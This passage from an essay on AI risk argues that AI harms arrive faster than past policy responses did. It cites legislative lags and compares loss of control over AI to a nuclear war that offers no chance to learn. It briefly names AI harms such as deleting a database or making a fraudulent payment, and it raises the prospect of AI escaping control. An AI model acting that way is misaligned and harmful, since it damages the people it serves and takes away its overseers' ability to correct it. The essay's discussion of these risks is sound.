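AI also moves much faster. The law against genetic discrimination came 18 years after the ethics programme began, and Britain's repayment rule came 23 years after Anderson's talk. Some AI harms, such as a deleted database or a fraudulent payment, show up almost at once, so researchers can study hundreds of cases, as Fitts and Jones did. But people may get no more chance to learn from a real loss of control than Schelling and Halperin had to learn from a real nuclear war.
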